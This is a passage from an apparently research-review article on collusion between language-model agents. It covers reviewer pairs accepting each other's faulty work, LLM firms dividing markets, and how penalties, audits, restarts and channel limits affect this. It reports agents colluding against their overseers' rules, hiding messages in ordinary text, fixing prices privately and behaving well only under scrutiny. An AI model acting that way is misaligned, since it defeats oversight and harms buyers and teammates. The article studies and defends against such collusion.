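| Rewards stopped, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewards continued, one agent replaced | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Rewards continued, both agents replaced | 12 | 79 | 16 |

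The unexplained penalty had no significant effect, but it only cancelled the 10 points for correctly accepting sound work, so an agent lost little by continuing. A message that named the violation had a much larger effect on GPT-6-Luna, with the same number of points at stake.

Once the rewards had ended, replacing one agent stopped the joint behaviour because the newcomer never accepted, though the remaining colluder still accepted in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. While the rewards continued, newcomers learned to accept too, even if they ran on a different model from their partner. Collusion formed again within five episodes in 69 of 90 such runs. This is evidence against Idowu and colleagues' suggestion that steadily introducing new agents and using different models would destabilise collusion, at least while the rewards continue.

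A restart also has to be complete. When Cahyono deleted only the past chat, only the private notes, or only the reasons for past verdicts, collusion continued in eight of nine combinations of model and deleted part. If the rewards stay the same, the fresh agents may start colluding again, as the DeepSeek pairs did.

Two agents that waive an impossible rule are a mild case of collusion, and Cahyono calls their first acceptances a reasonable adaptation. He also tried two market games, but fresh agents didn't compete by default in either, so he couldn't tell whether a failure to compete came from a lasting pact or from inertia. Whether restarting sellers would end price-fixing therefore remains untested.

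### A published graph of rules and penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of penalties on language-model sellers. Two firms repeatedly decide how much of two products to make, and they cannot message each other. The game comes from Lin and colleagues (2024), in which firms colluded by dividing the market, each leaving one product to the other.

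With that study's numbers, one firm can make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and the other has the opposite costs. The price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, the price is about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes only its cheaper product, it produces 60 units, the price rises to 70, and each firm earns 1,800 a round.

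The researchers compared three conditions:

- In the first, the firms had no rules beyond an instruction to maximise long-run profit.
- In the second, the prompt prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that their decisions might be monitored.
- In the third, a fixed program watched the firms' output and applied penalties from a published "governance graph". The graph has states (active, warning, fined and suspended) and arrows for the permitted moves between them, including ways back to good standing.

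The program checked for firms that changed output in step or kept their outputs unusually similar, products dominated by one firm, and firms that concentrated on one product. Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could not produce for a few rounds. Before each decision, both firms read a notice that gave their status and explained how to improve it.

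Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that penalties deter collusion if the chance of a penalty times its size is at least the gain from colluding. In the example, each firm gains about 356 a round by dividing the market. A 35% fine takes 630 of the 1,800 profit, so to deter collusion it has to be imposed at least 56% of the time. A 100% fine has to be imposed only 20% of the time.

They ran each condition 90 times, with three models playing against copies of themselves and against each other. They scored each run from 0 to 4, based on how far the firms' specialisation and the products' concentration exceeded equilibrium levels. The complete division described above would score 4.

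| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Published penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs scoring 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The penalties lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. The ban had mixed effects, lowering the score of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 and raising that of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

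These results support enforced penalties over prohibition alone, but they are weaker evidence that buyers benefit. The score measures specialisation and concentration, which the program punished directly, and the notices included instructions to diversify. A lower score therefore shows that the firms complied. Buyers gain only if prices also fall, and the study doesn't report prices. Total profit fell by 16%, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute this to both weaker collusion and the fines.

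The notices and fines were also introduced together, so either could have caused most of the effect. Cahyono's audit message suggests that an explanation can matter more than the money. Adding a condition with notices but no fines would separate their effects.

A firm could also learn to stay just inside published limits. To return to good standing, one condition was a concentration index (the sum of the squared market shares) of no more than 0.65. With two firms, this allows one of them to hold up to 77% of the market for a product, compared with 64% in the equilibrium above. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend testing the system with more firms and with direct communication.

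Mixing models did not help here. Without rules, pairs of different models averaged between 2.93 and 3.60, and pairs of the same model between 2.80 and 3.20. In Lee's pricing experiment, by contrast, a market with four sellers, each using a different model, was almost competitive. Mixing models may help with some combinations, but a regulator can't rely on it.

### Auditing messages and auditing actions

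An audit of messages can catch a plan before anyone acts on it and show who proposed it. But collusion often begins without an explicit agreement for an audit to find. Among Cahyono's 45 colluding pairs, an AI judge found an explicit agreement at the start of collusion in only nine. Idowu and colleagues add that language models can hide messages inside ordinary text.

Messages can also suggest collusion that has no effect. In the private-channel experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, models whose conversations became more suspicious did not tend to have coalitions that gained more (the correlation across 19 models was −0.24, indistinguishable from zero). The suspicion ratings also depended on the judge, and a smaller judge model gave lower ratings. Still, they report that auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion, as did checking agents' claims before others relied on them.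 Message audits therefore seem useful against agents that plan in plain language.

An audit of agents' actions can detect a pact that was never put into words, but the auditor needs a standard of honest behaviour to compare them with. The standard was easy to set in Cahyono's experiment, where any acceptance broke the rule. In a market, the auditor has to know roughly what competing sellers would charge, because identical prices are consistent with both competition and collusion. A coalition that only shifts reward away from its teammates may also not show up in the team's score.

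An action audit may show that something went wrong without showing who was responsible. In the earlier ticket example, A and B agreed that A would take Tests and B would take Search, which left C with Login and lowered the team's score from 21 to 17. An auditor who checks whether any one agent could have raised the score by choosing differently will find that none could. Even A and B together could not have raised it while C stayed on Login. The auditor can detect the loss only by comparing the team with one that had no pact, and needs the messages to show that A and B arranged it.

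The same problem arises in markets, where one firm can come to dominate a product simply because the other stopped selling it. In one notice in *Institutional AI*, a firm was losing 100% of its profit to fines while its only competitor had a clear record.

Fining innocent sellers is unfair and also weakens deterrence. Suppose the regulator in the two-seller example also wrongly fines competing sellers in 5% of rounds. Leaving the pact then leads to an average loss of 3 a round instead of 0, so the threshold falls from 2/3 to 8/15 with fines, and from 7/9 to 2/3 with leniency. The wrongful fines cancel much of the deterrent effect of enforcement. An auditor could reduce them by using price patterns only to decide what to investigate, and requiring further evidence for a fine. Idowu and colleagues also recommend some random audits, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect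 scrutiny.

### Private channels and public offers

Removing private channels makes collusion harder, but it also takes away a defence against divide-and-rule. Two customers who can't talk must each guess whether the other will sign an exclusive contract, and a seller can profit from their fear. Publishing offers lets each customer see whether the seller has paid another more, but it also lets rival sellers see each other's prices. Anthropic's agents used a public board to match prices to the penny.

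Publication helps a cartel mainly by exposing members who cheat sooner, which makes undercutting less tempting. Competition authorities take this effect seriously. In one case described by Idowu and colleagues, the European Commission had container shipping companies stop announcing non-binding plans to raise prices. For similar reasons, antitrust practitioners often recommend sealed bids, which let a cartel member undercut the others without their noticing right away.

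Short delays in detecting undercutting do little to prevent collusion between patient agents. If the discount factor is 0.9, a defector has to collect 18 per round for eight rounds before undercutting is profitable, because 0.9⁷ is above 4/9 and 0.9⁸ is below it. A seller that suddenly loses all its customers will also guess the reason without seeing any prices. Hiding offers therefore works best where sales vary a lot anyway, because a lost customer could then be bad luck.

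Restricting communication can also cause the collusion it is meant to prevent. The pairs in Cahyono's experiment colluded under a rule that the 200-character limit made impossible to follow. When he told them that they could send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work, the other agent accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases across the three models. This required no detection or punishment. Before narrowing a channel, a principal should check that the agents can still do their work honestly.

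The two aims conflict most when one rule covers everyone. Customers, unlike rival sellers, need to see what a seller offers other customers. A platform could show customers every offer and give rivals only delayed or averaged figures, as Idowu and colleagues suggest for information about competitors. Some customers would still show a quote to a rival seller to get a better deal, which would reveal the price cut but also put pressure on the rival to lower its own price.

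The better-supported choice depends on who could collude and who could be divided:

| Setting | Private channels | Offers | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few sellers and many buyers | Close those between sellers | Hide from rival sellers, or delay | Anthropic's agents fixed minimum prices in private; the case for hiding offers comes mostly from human markets |
| One strong seller and a few customers | Keep those between customers | Show to all customers and require equal terms | Landeo and Spier's experiment with people |
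| A team with a shared task | Keep, but record and audit | Not applicable | Nakamura and colleagues' tests of audits |
| Debaters before a judge | Close those between debaters | Not applicable | Theory only |

Customers facing a strong seller need to be able to talk to each other, and they also need a rule against the seller making them different offers. In Landeo and Spier's experiment, talking didn't protect the buyers when the seller could make such offers. Closing a private channel between agents on a team would also remove useful coordination, and there is no reliable evidence that a private channel by itself changes what most models do. Debaters have less need to talk privately, since everything useful they have to say is for the judge.

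The hardest case is a market with only a few agents on each side, where the sellers could collude and each could also divide the customers. A neutral auditor could check that offers treat customers equally without publishing them. But an auditor that sees every offer could sell that information to the sellers or tell each side something different, so it would need checking too. No published experiment appears to have varied both private channels and public offers in the same market. Such an experiment would show how much guarding against either collusion or the division of customers increases the risk of the other.
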